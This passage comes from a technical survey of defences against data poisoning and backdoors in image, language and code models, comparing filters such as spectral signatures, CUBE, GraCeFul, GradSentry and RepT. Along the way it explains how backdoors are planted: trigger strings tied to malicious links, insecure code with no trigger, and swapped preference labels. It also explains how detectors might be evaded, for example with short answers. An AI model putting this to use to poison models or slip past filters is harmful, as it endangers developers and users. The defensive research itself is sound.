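Down-weighting avoids an all-or-nothing decision but leaves the example with some influence. The L2,1 norm limits a distant row's effect on the centre but never reduces it to zero. In the earlier example with the values 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, reweighting put the centre at 2.96, whereas removing the 100 moved it to 2.

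The weights help even less when corrupted rows are no farther from the centre than clean ones. In the first section's example with 10,000 features, every row would get almost the same weight, so the planted rows would shift the centre about as far as they shift an ordinary mean.

### Weights that fade during training

One can also weight the training loss so that errors on suspect examples count for less. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that these weights can lose their effect when a deep network trains for long enough. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. The weights strongly affected how many test images the network called dogs early in training, but there was no clear relationship after 1,000 epochs. On average, 82%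 of the differently weighted models agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point.

Suppose a network can fit every example exactly, and its loss on each one is a weight *w* times the squared error. The loss is zero at the exact fit for any positive weight, so the weight affects only the speed of learning. If the examples did not influence one another, each error would shrink in proportion to e^(−*wt*), where *t* is training time. An example with weight 0.01 would take 100 times as long to fit as one with weight 1, but the network would eventually fit any example unless its weight were zero, which amounts to removing it.

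Classifiers usually train with the cross-entropy loss, which never quite reaches zero. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) shows mathematically that, with this loss, training converges to the boundary with the widest margin, whatever the weights, when a straight boundary can separate the classes. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) explains that a weight of 3 is equivalent to including the example three times, and copies do not move the widest-margin boundary.

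Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the theory to weights that change during training. They proved that very wide networks end up making nearly the same predictions with and without weights, as long as every weight settles at a value above zero. Their result covers weights on individual examples, whereas Byrd and Lipton weighted whole classes. When Byrd and Lipton repeated their experiment with 5% of the labels flipped, the class weights still had little effect.

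Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which discourages large network weights, preserved some of the effect of weighting examples, as did batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training. Dropout, which switches off random units, did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025), a small replication with three runs per setting, also found that L2 helped and dropout did not. The differences between weightings had vanished by about epoch 230. When one class had far fewer images than the other, weighting did not correct the imbalance, even with L2. The theory of Zhai and colleagues suggests that a penalty preserves the effect only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data.

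Wang and colleagues instead restored the effect of the weights by changing the loss. Cross-entropy falls exponentially as the network becomes more confident in the given label, and their loss falls more slowly. With weights, it gave up to 9% higher test accuracy than cross-entropy. This is only a partial remedy for corrupted data. In their linear theory, the final classifier still gives every training example its stated label, so the model would still learn a down-weighted false label. The low weight only lets the example lie closer to the decision boundary.

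The effect of weighting therefore depends on training time. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) shows, in a simplified model of unbalanced classes, that weights change how quickly a network learns each distinction but not what it finally learns. In the paper's experiment with handwritten digits, two classes had 100 images each and two had 10 each. Ordinary training separated the two small classes only at step 183, while weighted training had made balanced progress on all four classes by step 70. Byrd and Lipton observed a similar effect with BERT. Models with extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle, whereas developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four.

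Down-weighting is more reliable in short fine-tuning runs than in long training. When the developer is confident that an example is corrupt, removing it is safer than down-weighting it. Removing part of a group also has a lasting effect: Byrd and Lipton found that leaving out some of a class's images changed the trained model. But halving a group of 500 poisoned examples still leaves 250, which is often enough for a backdoor.

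### When to correct a label

Relabelling makes sense when the input is genuine, the label is wrong and someone can establish the right one. For example, correcting the label on a dog photograph marked "cat" keeps a useful and perhaps unusual example. Relabelling is harder to justify when the photograph is ambiguous or fits none of the available labels.

Automatic relabelling can introduce new errors. In the food photographs from the previous section, about 35% of the images that the averaged margin flagged had correct labels. Suppose a program gives new labels to 1,000 such images, and 80% of its replacements for wrong labels are right. It corrects 520 labels, leaves 130 wrong and replaces 350 correct labels with wrong ones. The 1,000 images now have 480 wrong labels, down from 650. Deleting all 1,000 would remove the 650 wrong labels but would also lose 350 good examples. A reviewer who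 can confirm the existing label avoids both problems. Another option is to keep the image and train on it without its label, as DivideMix does.

Poisoned examples are poor candidates for relabelling. In a clean-label attack, the label is already correct. Changing the label of a marked plane from "bird" to "plane" might weaken the backdoor, because the mark would no longer always appear with the label "bird". But if the detector missed many of the marked planes, the network would still train on those with the attacker's label. The relabelled images would also still contain any other changes the attacker had made. Deleting them is simpler and usually does little harm.

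### Retraining from scratch

After removing the flagged examples, Tran's group trained a new network from random weights. Continuing to train the original network on the cleaned data takes less compute, but it may leave the backdoor in place.

Suppose a linear model has one weight for a bird-like shape and another for the attacker's mark, and poisoning has raised the second weight to 5. The mark's value is zero in clean images, so further training on them leaves that weight at 5. In a new model trained on clean images, the weight starts near zero and stays there. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, would eventually weaken the old backdoor, but with a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0005, halving the weight would take about 14,000 steps.

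Further training on clean data might disturb a backdoor in a deep network, because the trigger shares weights with ordinary features, but clean data doesn't specifically train the network to ignore the trigger. A developer who fine-tuned an existing model can return to the version from before it was trained on the suspect data, if that version is trustworthy.

Some methods instead filter the data during the first training run. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) introduced EPIC, one of the filters compared in the first section, in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*. It starts dropping examples with isolated gradients after a few epochs, before the attack takes effect. They compared it with methods that clean the data and then retrain, under gradient-matching attacks on CIFAR-10 with 200 training epochs. The percentage after EPIC's name is the share of the data it selects as candidates for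 removal in each round.

| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy | Time (hours:minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 95.0% | 1:18 |
| Spectral signatures | 10% | 93.0% | 3:22 |
| Activation clustering | 11% | 90.9% | 2:33 |
| EPIC, 10% | 2.3% | 92.5% | 1:50 |
| EPIC, 20% | 1.0% | 89.7% | 1:35 |
| EPIC, 30% | 0.7% | 87.1% | 1:28 |

Raising the EPIC setting from 10% to 30% reduced attack success by only 1.6 percentage points but cost more than five points of accuracy.

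Yang's group also searched for the smallest subset of poisons that was enough for an attack to succeed. A gradient-matching attack on a network trained from scratch needed only about 8% of its 500 poisons, while a bullseye polytope attack on an existing network, with only the last layer trained, needed about 90%. This may help explain why EPIC nearly stopped the gradient-matching attack in the first section's comparison despite finding few of the poisons.

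### When to repeat detection

A second round of detection can find a small poisoned group that a larger one had hidden. It is also worthwhile if the retrained model still responds to a known trigger, or if the developer has added new data.

A fixed budget provides no rule for when to stop repeating the removal, because each round removes the same number of examples even when none are poisoned. In the ten-class example, five rounds would remove 18,750 examples, more than a third of the dataset. Each further round therefore needs evidence that poisoned examples may remain, such as variance that is still higher than clean data would produce. The robust filters inside SPECTRE use this kind of test to decide when to stop.

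Failed cleaning can also leave a model worse off. In the pixel test, the original spectral method removed only clean images, and the attack then succeeded more often. Those removals raised the poisoned share of the label only from 2.4% to 2.5%, so the attack's higher success rate may well be partly due to chance. Repeating the same method with the same representation would probably remove more clean images. Trying a different layer or whitening would be a better next step.

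### Checks after cleaning

The first check is accuracy on clean test data. In Tran's 18 ResNet attacks with 250 poisoned images, accuracy after retraining ranged from 92.2% to 93.0%, compared with 92.7% for a network trained on clean data. With 10,000 test images, each figure has a standard error of about 0.25 percentage points, so these differences are not evidence that cleaning helped or harmed accuracy.

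Overall accuracy can hide damage to a small group. If accuracy on 1% of the test images falls from 90% to 50%, overall accuracy drops by 0.4 points. The developer should measure accuracy separately for each important subgroup and check the lowest figure. This requires choosing the subgroups in advance and collecting enough test images from each. With 100 images from a subgroup and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error is three points.

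If the trigger is known, the developer can measure the attack success rate directly. This rate should be compared with a clean model's, because ordinary mistakes sometimes match the attacker's label. In one of Tran's attacks on the label "cat", the success rate after cleaning was 8.3%, but a clean network also put 8.0% of the marked images in that class. The test should use the full training schedule, because a short trial run could make a defence look better than it is. In Yang's experiments, undefended gradient-matching attacks succeeded 25% of the time after 40 epochs and 45% after 200.

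The last check is to remove the same number of examples from each class at random, retrain, and compare the results over several runs. In the class with 5,000 clean and 250 poisoned examples, removing 375 at random would remove about 18 poisoned ones and leave 232, so the attack should still work. If attack success falls as much as it did with the detector, the detector probably wasn't responsible. The random runs also show how much accuracy the model loses because it has less data. They would have helped explain the puzzling accuracy losses in the first section's gradient-matching tests.

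## Screening data for language and code models

Most of the detectors described so far examine one class at a time, but datasets that pair questions with written answers, or program functions with summaries, have no classes. Every example can have a different output, and the model gives a probability for each of tens of thousands of tokens at every position. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) note in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* that this rules out defences built on a classifier's few output probabilities.

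A detector can treat the whole dataset as one group, but it then loses the benefit of splitting by label. In CIFAR-10, splitting by label raised the share of marked planes from 0.5% to about 5%. A single group also retains differences in topic and length, which often determine the dominant directions of text embeddings.

The poisoned share of the training data can be far smaller than in the image experiments. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, while 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

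The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the clean ones were about as long, the largest training set had 155 million documents. By the earlier variance formula, the 250 poisoned documents would add as much variance as the natural variance σ² only if their mean lay almost 800σ from the clean mean. For most flagged documents to be poisoned, a filter would need a false-positive rate below about one in 620,000. Researchers have tested most filters for language models on fine-tuning sets, which are much smaller.

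### Clustering hidden states or gradients

CUBE, a 2022 method by Ganqu Cui and others, is similar to activation clustering. The developer trains a model on the suspect data, records each example's last hidden state, and reduces these vectors to a few dimensions. The HDBSCAN algorithm then groups the examples by finding dense regions, so the developer doesn't have to set the number of groups in advance. After filtering, the developer must retrain the model.

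Wu and colleagues tested CUBE on Llama-2-7B, a 2023 language model, with trivia questions, 10% of which were poisoned. CUBE cut the success rate of three attacks from 95–99% to zero, but accuracy on clean questions fell by three to four percentage points. In a plot of the hidden states, the clean examples formed separate groups that lay far apart, and so did the poisoned ones. A gap between two groups was therefore not good evidence of poisoning, which may explain the loss of accuracy.

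Their own method, GraCeFul, clusters gradients instead and runs before any fine-tuning:

1. Compute each example's gradient for the output layer, which turns the last hidden state into a score for every token. In Llama-2-7B, this gradient is a table with 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns.
2. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the table as a sum of waves, as JPEG compression does with photographs.
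3. Keep only the lowest frequencies, one eighth in each direction. This leaves 1/64 of the table, or about two million numbers.
4. Reduce these to 32 with principal component analysis.
5. Merge similar examples step by step (hierarchical clustering) until two clusters remain, and discard the smaller one.

Wu and colleagues move the gradients into the frequency domain because earlier work found that models learn backdoors faster than ordinary behaviour there. To save computation, they keep only the low frequencies, which hold most of a gradient's energy (the sum of its squared entries). In its standard form, the transform only rotates the data, preserving all distances and angles between gradients, so it cannot create a separation by itself. Any benefit must come from step 3, which drops most of the numbers. The division into low and high frequencies is partly arbitrary, because reordering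 the hidden units throughout the network would change the frequencies but not the model's outputs. A comparison with random projections of the same size would show whether frequency matters.

### Scoring each gradient separately

Clustering requires enough examples to form groups, and GraCeFul's last step assumes that the poisoned group is the smaller one. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, avoid both requirements by giving each example a score that depends only on its own gradient. GradSentry takes the first eighth of the rows and columns of the same output-layer gradient and computes the 16 largest singular values. It divides them by their sum to get shares *p*₁ to *p*₁₆, and the score is their normalised entropy:

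score = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + … + *p*₁₆ log *p*₁₆) / log 16.

The score is 0 if one direction accounts for the whole gradient and 1 if all 16 contribute equally. It is 0.25 with two equal directions, 0.5 with four, and 0.70 with seven. A high score suggests that an example is poisoned. Zhao and colleagues argue that a poisoned example has to teach the model both the ordinary task and the link between trigger and response, which spreads its gradient over more directions.

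GradSentry fits a smooth curve to the distribution of scores and sets the cut-off at the lowest point between the clean and poisoned peaks. If there aren't two clear peaks, it uses 0.7. The examples therefore still affect one another's classification through the cut-off, but they don't affect one another's scores.

Zhao and colleagues compared the three filters on Llama-2-7B with 10% of the fine-tuning data poisoned. Their datasets included WebQA, which has 3,401 training questions. In the attack shown here, they inserted rare strings such as "cf" and "mn" into the questions and added an invitation to click a malicious link to the answers. The paper reports recall and F1, from which precision can be calculated as F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1). For GradSentry, this is 0.715/1.285, or 56%. The last two columns are calculated using the dataset's size.

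| Filter | Recall | F1 | Precision | Poisoned examples missed, of 340 | Clean examples removed, of 3,061 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSentry | 100% | 71.5% | 56% | 0 | 271 |
| GraCeFul | 88.5% | 93.9% | 100% | 39 | 0 |
| CUBE | 100% | 52.3% | 35% | 0 | 620 |

All three filters reduced the attack's success rate from 84.6% to zero, so the 39 poisoned examples that GraCeFul missed were too few to keep the backdoor working. Accuracy on clean questions was 39.4% without a filter and between 38.7% and 39.7% with one. By these measures, CUBE's 620 unnecessary removals did little harm. GradSentry took 99 seconds, GraCeFul 194 and CUBE 257.

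WebQA was the hardest of the four datasets for GradSentry. On the other three, GradSentry found every poisoned example and had an F1 of at least 97%, while GraCeFul found at least 98% of the poisoned examples. CUBE's F1 ranged from 31% to 71%. GradSentry also found all the poisoned examples when Zhao and colleagues varied the poisoned share from 1% to 90%. When more than half the examples were poisoned, the average F1 of the two clustering methods fell to 50% or less. This drop is expected for GraCeFul, because the smaller cluster is then the clean one.

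### False alarms on clean data

A developer who screens a new dataset usually doesn't know whether it contains poisoned examples. Zhao and colleagues also ran the filters on clean data, where every removal is a mistake.

| Dataset | Removed by GradSentry | Removed by GraCeFul | Removed by CUBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 10.6% | 47.5% | 20.6% |
| FreebaseQA | 0.06% | 4.3% | 33.8% |
| CoQA | 0.06% | 22.4% | 43.2% |
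| NQ | 0.6% | 8.3% | 8.8% |

GraCeFul removed no clean WebQA examples when poison was present, but it removed almost half of them when there was none. It always forms two clusters and discards one, so when there is no poisoned group to separate, it splits the clean examples. As with activation clustering, the developer needs a separate test of whether the smaller cluster is poisoned.

GradSentry's automatic cut-off can also fail badly. When GradSentry used gradients from one middle layer instead of the output layer, recall was 100% but F1 was 18.2%, the same as flagging every example when 10% are poisoned. The best possible cut-off on the same scores would have given an F1 of 95%, so the scores separated poisoned from clean examples well, and the problem was the rule for choosing the cut-off.

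### What the gradient score may be measuring

Response length might explain much of GradSentry's success. Fine-tuning usually counts only errors in the answer. The output-layer gradient is then a sum with one term per answer token, each the product of a prediction error and a hidden state. Each term has rank one, so the gradient's rank cannot exceed the number of tokens in the answer. A six-token answer can therefore score at most log 6/log 16, or about 0.65, which is below the default cut-off of 0.7.

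The attack appends ", and click", a link and "for more information" to answers that are often just a name or a date. This adds at least seven tokens, so the poisoned examples would tend to score higher even if the added text were harmless. An attack that replaced one short answer with another, such as "Paris" with "Rome", might add no directions. A developer could test whether the added length raises the scores by appending a harmless phrase of the same length to some clean answers and checking whether GradSentry flags them.

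Zhao and colleagues tested an attack designed to evade their filter, GradSentry. They added ordinary sentences to the question and kept only the first 50% or 70% of the correct answer before the malicious phrase. GradSentry still found every poisoned example. But the attack kept the full malicious phrase, so they did not test whether shorter or more varied responses would escape detection.

The task is also easy because the fixed phrase ends a tenth of the training answers, so a simple count of repeated phrases would find every poisoned example. The comparison would be more informative if each poisoned answer were worded differently.

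Llama-2-7B is also an old model, but Zhao and colleagues plotted the scores for six others, including Qwen2.5-7B and GLM-4-9B from 2024, and found a similar separation on FreebaseQA. The best cut-off varied from about 0.70 to 0.80, so a developer would have to set it again for each model. They also fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-2-7B instead of a small added set. The detection figures were identical because the filter computes its scores before fine-tuning begins, so this result is not independent confirmation.

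### Tuning spectral signatures for code

Program code offers an attacker many ways to hide a trigger, because a program can change in form without changing what it does. The study *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* used models that summarise Python functions in a sentence. The poisoned functions all had the same false summary, which described the function as loading safely from disk. The triggers were of three kinds:

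- a fixed piece of dead code, which never affects the program's result
- dead code generated with random variations (a "grammatical" trigger)
- new variable names chosen to suit each function (an "adaptive" trigger)

Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time, even with 1% of the data poisoned. The researchers then applied the spectral-signature algorithm with 28 settings to each of nine attacks, making 252 combinations. They varied the model that supplied the representations (CodeBERT or CodeT5), the share of the data removed (10% or 15%) and the number of singular vectors, *k*, from 1 to 50.

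The original algorithm uses one singular vector. With several, a natural score is the sum of a row's squared projections onto all of them. In the earlier two-column example, the leading direction gave clean and poisoned rows the same average score of 100. Adding the second direction raises the poisoned average to 159 and the clean average only to 101, but the groups still overlap heavily because the clean scores have a standard deviation of about 141. Extra directions can therefore include a signal that the first one misses, but without whitening, natural variation can still hide it.

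The table gives the average attack success rate after filtering and retraining.

| Share of data poisoned | *k* from 1 to 3 | *k* from 10 to 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.8% | 10.8% |
| 5% | 75.9% | 82.2% |
| 10% | 90.1% | 91.7% |

Using more directions made a very large difference at 1% poison. This fits SPECTRE's results, where a weak pixel attack showed up only in later directions. The researchers also conclude that fewer directions work better at 5% and 10%, but those differences are small and the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely. Removing 15% of the data worked better than removing 10%, with average success rates of 67% and 78%.

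Larger attacks were harder to stop even though they create more variance, partly because more poisoned examples remain after filtering. If 10% of the data is poisoned and the filter removes nine in ten of those examples, about 1% of the data is still poisoned, and an attack of that size always succeeded without a defence.

Earlier work on code usually set *k* to 10 and removed 1.5 times as many examples as the attacker had poisoned. This stopped all three attacks at a 1% poisoning rate, but at 5% the grammatical trigger still worked every time. The best of the 28 settings reduced that trigger's success rate to 4%. Across the nine attacks, the best setting led to a lower attack success rate than the usual one in five cases, by 50 percentage points on average. However, the researchers found the best setting by retraining the model and testing it with the known trigger, which a defender who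 doesn't know the trigger cannot do.

Retraining for every setting takes a lot of computation, so the researchers looked for a measure that predicts attack success with less. They recommend the share of kept examples that are clean. Its rank correlation with a successful defence was 0.76, compared with 0.31 for recall. When the poisoned share and the number of removals are fixed, the two measures must rank settings identically, and changing the removals from 10% to 15% alters the ranking only slightly. It is therefore puzzling that their reported correlations for attacks with 5% poison differ so much, at 0.57 and −0.05. Both measures require knowing which examples are poisoned, so a defender could use them only with planted test poisons.

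A smaller test used Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a code model from 2024, with 1% poison. Raising *k* from 10 to 50 halved the success of the adaptive trigger, from 25% to 12.5%, and of the grammatical one, from 100% to 50%. The fixed trigger still worked every time. For the grammatical trigger, the filter removed about 96% of the poisoned examples at both settings and left almost exactly the same share of poison, so the improvement may be due to chance in training. In a set of 250,000 functions with 1% poison, the remaining 4% would be about 100 examples. In fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share, so a filter with high recall can still leave enough for an attack.

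The code study also compared the adaptive examples that the filter found with those it missed. With CodeBERT at 5% poison, the missed functions were longer, averaging 164 tokens against 126 for those it found. With CodeT5 they were shorter, averaging 44 tokens against 59. Length therefore affected detection in opposite directions for the two models, and a correction that works for one representation could make detection worse with another.

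### Insecure code without a trigger

An attacker may not need a trigger. Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, studied models that write Python code from a description. The poisoned examples kept the original description and replaced the secure code with a version that does the same job but has a security flaw. The model would then tend to write insecure code for similar requests.

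The training set had 1,200 examples, of which 60 to 240 were poisoned. Improta tested three models with spectral signatures and activation clustering, and ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known insecure patterns. The spectral method flagged about 120 examples in nearly every test, so the table compares its precision with that of 120 examples chosen at random.

| Share poisoned | Random choice | Spectral, CodeBERT | Spectral, CodeT5+ | Spectral, AST-T5 | Semgrep |
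|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 14% | 7% | 30% |
| 10% | 10% | 5% | 21% | 8% | 54% |
| 15% | 15% | 7% | 42% | 9% | 68% |
| 20% | 20% | 3% | 50% | 25% | 80% |

With CodeT5+, the spectral method was better than chance but never found more than 28% of the poisoned examples. With CodeBERT, it was no better than chance and usually worse. Improta attributes this to CodeBERT's weaker representations.

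The choice of representation may be a more basic problem. Improta took the rows for the spectral method from the encoder, the part of the network that processes the description. The attack doesn't change the description, so a poisoned example's row can differ only through what the network has learned from the insecure code. A representation that includes the code, or a gradient that depends on both parts, would at least reflect the altered code directly. The study also measures how closely the generated code matches correct solutions, but not how often the models produced the insecure versions, so it is unclear how thoroughly they had learned the poison the detectors were meant to find.

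Activation clustering did no better. Improta combined two dimensionality reduction methods with two clustering algorithms. With 20% of the examples poisoned, the best F1 score was 0.40 for AST-T5 and 0.34 for CodeT5+, while flagging every example would have scored 0.33. On clean data, one combination misclassified 61% of the examples and another misclassified 1%.

Semgrep's recall stayed near 60% whatever the share of poisoned examples. Its precision rose mainly because there were more poisoned examples to find. It raised 91 false alarms on the clean set but only 38 after insecure examples replaced 240 secure ones, so it had probably flagged many of the secure versions too. Static analysis works this well because it looks directly for security flaws. It would not help against false summaries, and an attacker can choose flaws that its rules don't cover.

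### Tracing a bad output back to its source

All these filters search for poisoned examples without information about what the poison does. The search is much easier if someone has seen the model misbehave. RepT, the method by Li and colleagues that joins a hidden state to a gradient, ranks training examples by their similarity to an observed bad output.

They tested RepT on three models with seven or eight billion parameters. For the backdoor test, they fine-tuned each model on 5,000 instructions, 250 of which had the prefix "TY" and a response with altered sentiment. For each of 1,000 new prompts with the trigger, RepT ranked all the training examples. On average, at least 99.7% of the top 250 were poisoned. Since there were 250 poisoned examples, this figure is both the precision and the recall. The best competing method reached 7.7%, close to the 5% expected by chance.

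RepT also worked when the bad examples contained no trigger. In one test, Li and colleagues mixed 250 harmful instructions and responses with 4,750 ordinary examples, and between 96.6% and 99.2% of the 250 examples RepT ranked highest were harmful. When they repeated this test on a model with 70 billion parameters, 98.5% of the top 100 were harmful. In another test, 100 of 1,000 examples contained a factual error, such as "Na" as the symbol for silver, and between 88% and 98% of the top 100 were wrong. RepT can also score single tokens, and in one example it highlighted "Na" in the training text.

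These figures are much better than those of the filters on code, but RepT starts with far more information. It needs a bad output to trace, and there may be none until someone uses the backdoor's trigger. RepT's ranking also has no cutoff between poisoned and clean examples. It returns a top 250 even if the fine-tuning data contains only ten poisoned examples, or if the behaviour comes from pretraining and the fine-tuning data is clean.

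Audits of the finished model could supply the missing bad output. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) compares a fine-tuned model with its base model, picks the tasks where their predictions differ most, and looks for phrases that only the fine-tuned model keeps repeating. This requires no training data, but the auditor's list of tasks must include the one the attacker chose. Finding a trigger is harder. In *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), prompt-optimisation methods never recovered the planted triggers. Trying candidate tokens one by one worked where the backdoor was effective, but the researchers had put the real trigger on the candidate list.

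### Pretraining and preference data

The tests of GraCeFul, GradSentry, RepT and the code detectors all use fine-tuning data and models from 2024 or earlier, and none includes a pretraining corpus or preference data. Zhao and colleagues say that applying GradSentry to pretraining needs further investigation.

Computing time would not rule out using GradSentry on 155 million examples. It takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example on a seven-billion-parameter model, or 36 to 90 days in total on one processor, though whole documents would take longer than short questions. False alarms are a greater obstacle. Even at its lowest false-alarm rate on clean data, 0.06%, GradSentry would flag about 93,000 clean documents alongside the 250 poisoned ones. GraCeFul could not work at that scale because its clustering compares every pair of examples. RepT would need a new design because its score uses the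 boundary between a prompt and a response, which ordinary documents lack.

In preference data, each example consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked as better, and developers train models to favour the marked response. An attacker can poison this data by swapping the marks, without changing any text. The usual training loss depends only on the difference between the model's scores for the two responses, so a swap reverses the gradient's direction and changes its length. The relative sizes of the gradient's singular values stay the same, so GradSentry would give the swapped example the same score as the original. A detector would have to use the gradient's direction, or compare the marked preference with a judgement from a trusted source.

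## Testing whether the assumptions hold

Almost every filter described so far measures how unusual an example looks and treats that as evidence of corruption. This works only if corrupted examples differ from clean ones in the chosen representation, and in ways that clean examples do not differ from each other. Most corrupted examples must score above some cut-off, and the share of clean examples above it must be small compared with the poison fraction.

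Exact versions of this assumption appear in the low-rank recovery threshold, the separation lemma and SPECTRE's Gaussian guarantee. Backdoor researchers call the general form latent separability, meaning that poisoned and clean examples lie apart in the representation.

### Why a backdoor should leave a trace

A backdoor works only if it gives the network a feature it can use, so its mark must change the last representation. Suppose a classifier decides between "plane" and "bird" by taking the dot product of the last representation and a weight vector of norm 2. If adding the mark changes the result from −6 (plane) to 6 (bird), it must move the representation by a distance of at least 12/2 = 6.

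However, this argument compares a marked plane with the same plane without its mark, whereas a detector has to tell marked planes from birds, because both are labelled as birds. Training moves the marked planes to the birds' side of the boundary, and the argument does not guarantee that the two groups stay apart there. Tran and colleagues' experiments showed that they often do, but Hayase and colleagues suspected that SPECTRE sometimes failed because the network had merged them.

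The argument also leaves open whether a group of clean examples could produce the same trace.

### A backdoor or an ordinary feature

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature. They pasted computer-generated hats onto cat photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and left the labels unchanged. Networks trained on the altered dataset were more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else.

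If the cats' owners had really put hats on them and the resulting image files were identical, a detector that examines only the files would have to give the same answer in both cases, so it would be wrong in one of them.

An attacker may not have to change the training data. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet network label it "tennis ball". They also cite earlier work in which adding antlers to CIFAR-10 images made networks more likely to classify them as "deer". The networks learned these associations from genuine, correctly labelled images.

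A strong response to a small pattern does not prove that a model was attacked, because such weaknesses are also common in normally trained models. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched 56 such models from the internet and found 315 of these "natural backdoors". In one ImageNet network, a patch covering 0.9% of the image produced the same wrong label for 93.8% of 50,000 test photographs. In a model that classifies film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" could reverse the verdict on 90% of test reviews. The researchers attribute natural backdoors mainly to the composition of the datasets. However, they found the triggers by searching finished models, so a trigger need not correspond to any identifiable group of training examples.

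The indistinguishability argument rests on examples, and it does not imply that detectors fail in practice. It implies that their success depends on something besides the data matrix. Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by what they assume:

| Assumption | Where it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples lie apart in the representation | A rare clean group also lies apart, or the network merges the groups |
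| The trigger has a known form, such as a small change to the image | The trigger is a larger, ordinary object, such as a hat |
| Poisoned examples do not help the model classify clean ones | Correctly labelled poisoned examples may help |
| Many clean examples support every feature the model needs | Some useful features occur in only a few examples |

Attackers who design their examples for a known detector can also weaken latent separability. Guo and colleagues say more generally that each defence usually works well only under specific assumptions about the attacker.

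Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* that effective poisoning of a dataset is always statistically detectable, which seems to be the opposite conclusion. But their defender starts from a source that was once clean and asks whether someone has since altered it. A sudden increase in cats with hats would then be evidence of tampering, even though a single copy of the data could not show whether it had been altered. The proof also assumes that the order of the clean examples carries no information. Against an attacker with unlimited computing power, it guarantees only that a test can do better than guessing.

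### Looking for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training set. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an input, such as "contains the attacker's mark", and its support as the set of training examples that have the property.

To measure strength, they use the margin, which is the network's score for an example's given label minus its highest score for any other label. Let *g*(*k*) be the average margin on examples with the feature, for networks that trained on exactly *k* other examples with it. The strength is the gain from one more:

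*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*).

Suppose 500 marked planes in the training set raise the margin for "bird" on marked planes from −6 to 6. The average strength of the mark is 12/500, or 0.024. If 500 photographs of a rare dog breed raise the margin on that breed from −1 to 5, the average strength of the breed's feature is 6/500, or 0.012. The assumption requires the backdoor to be stronger than every other feature with the same number of supporting examples.

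The argument for this is that a backdoor is effective only if the margin is low without poisoned examples and high with them, so the margin must rise steeply somewhere in between. Khaddaj and colleagues reason that if another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to flag the planted one first. This last step is debatable, because a defender has a reason to care more about the planted trigger, which somebody knows about and intends to use.

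Their detection method works as follows:

1. Train 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the training set, and record every network's margin on every image.
2. For each image, fit one weight per training image, so that adding up the weights of the images a network trained on approximates its margin. This linear approximation is called a datamodel.
3. Choose a group size and a random group of that size. Swap one image in the group for one outside it, always making the swap that most increases the group's estimated strength, until no swap helps.
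4. Repeat step 3 from 1,000 random starts for each of ten group sizes, from 10 to 5,120.
5. Score each image by how often it ends up in a group, counting each appearance as one divided by the group size.
6. Remove the 10% of images with the highest scores and retrain.

Step 3 estimates a group's strength as the average weight its members have on one another's margins, minus the average weight that images outside the group have on those margins. The method therefore still looks for a cluster, but in a table of influences between examples instead of a table of representations.

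Training the networks for one experiment took about a day on 16 GPUs. Step 3 uses an approximate search because finding the best group exactly is computationally intractable in general. A commercial solver needed several days even for a simplified version of the problem.

### How well the method works

The table gives the success rates of eight attacks on CIFAR-10 after each defence. Inverse self-paced learning relies on the third assumption in the earlier table, that poisoned examples do not help the model classify clean ones.

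| Attack | Stated share poisoned | No defence | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Inverse self-paced learning | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels changed, trigger A | 1.5% | 87.9% | 73.8% | 87.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Labels changed, trigger A | 5% | 96.4% | 95.4% | not reported | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Labels changed, trigger B | 1.5% | 50.5% | 10.4% | 55.7% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Labels changed, trigger B | 5% | 99.2% | 95.9% | not reported | 0.8% | 2.3% |
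| Labels kept, images perturbed | 1.5% | 15.7% | 0.8% | 7.7% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Labels kept, images perturbed | 5% | 58.6% | 0.7% | 46.8% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
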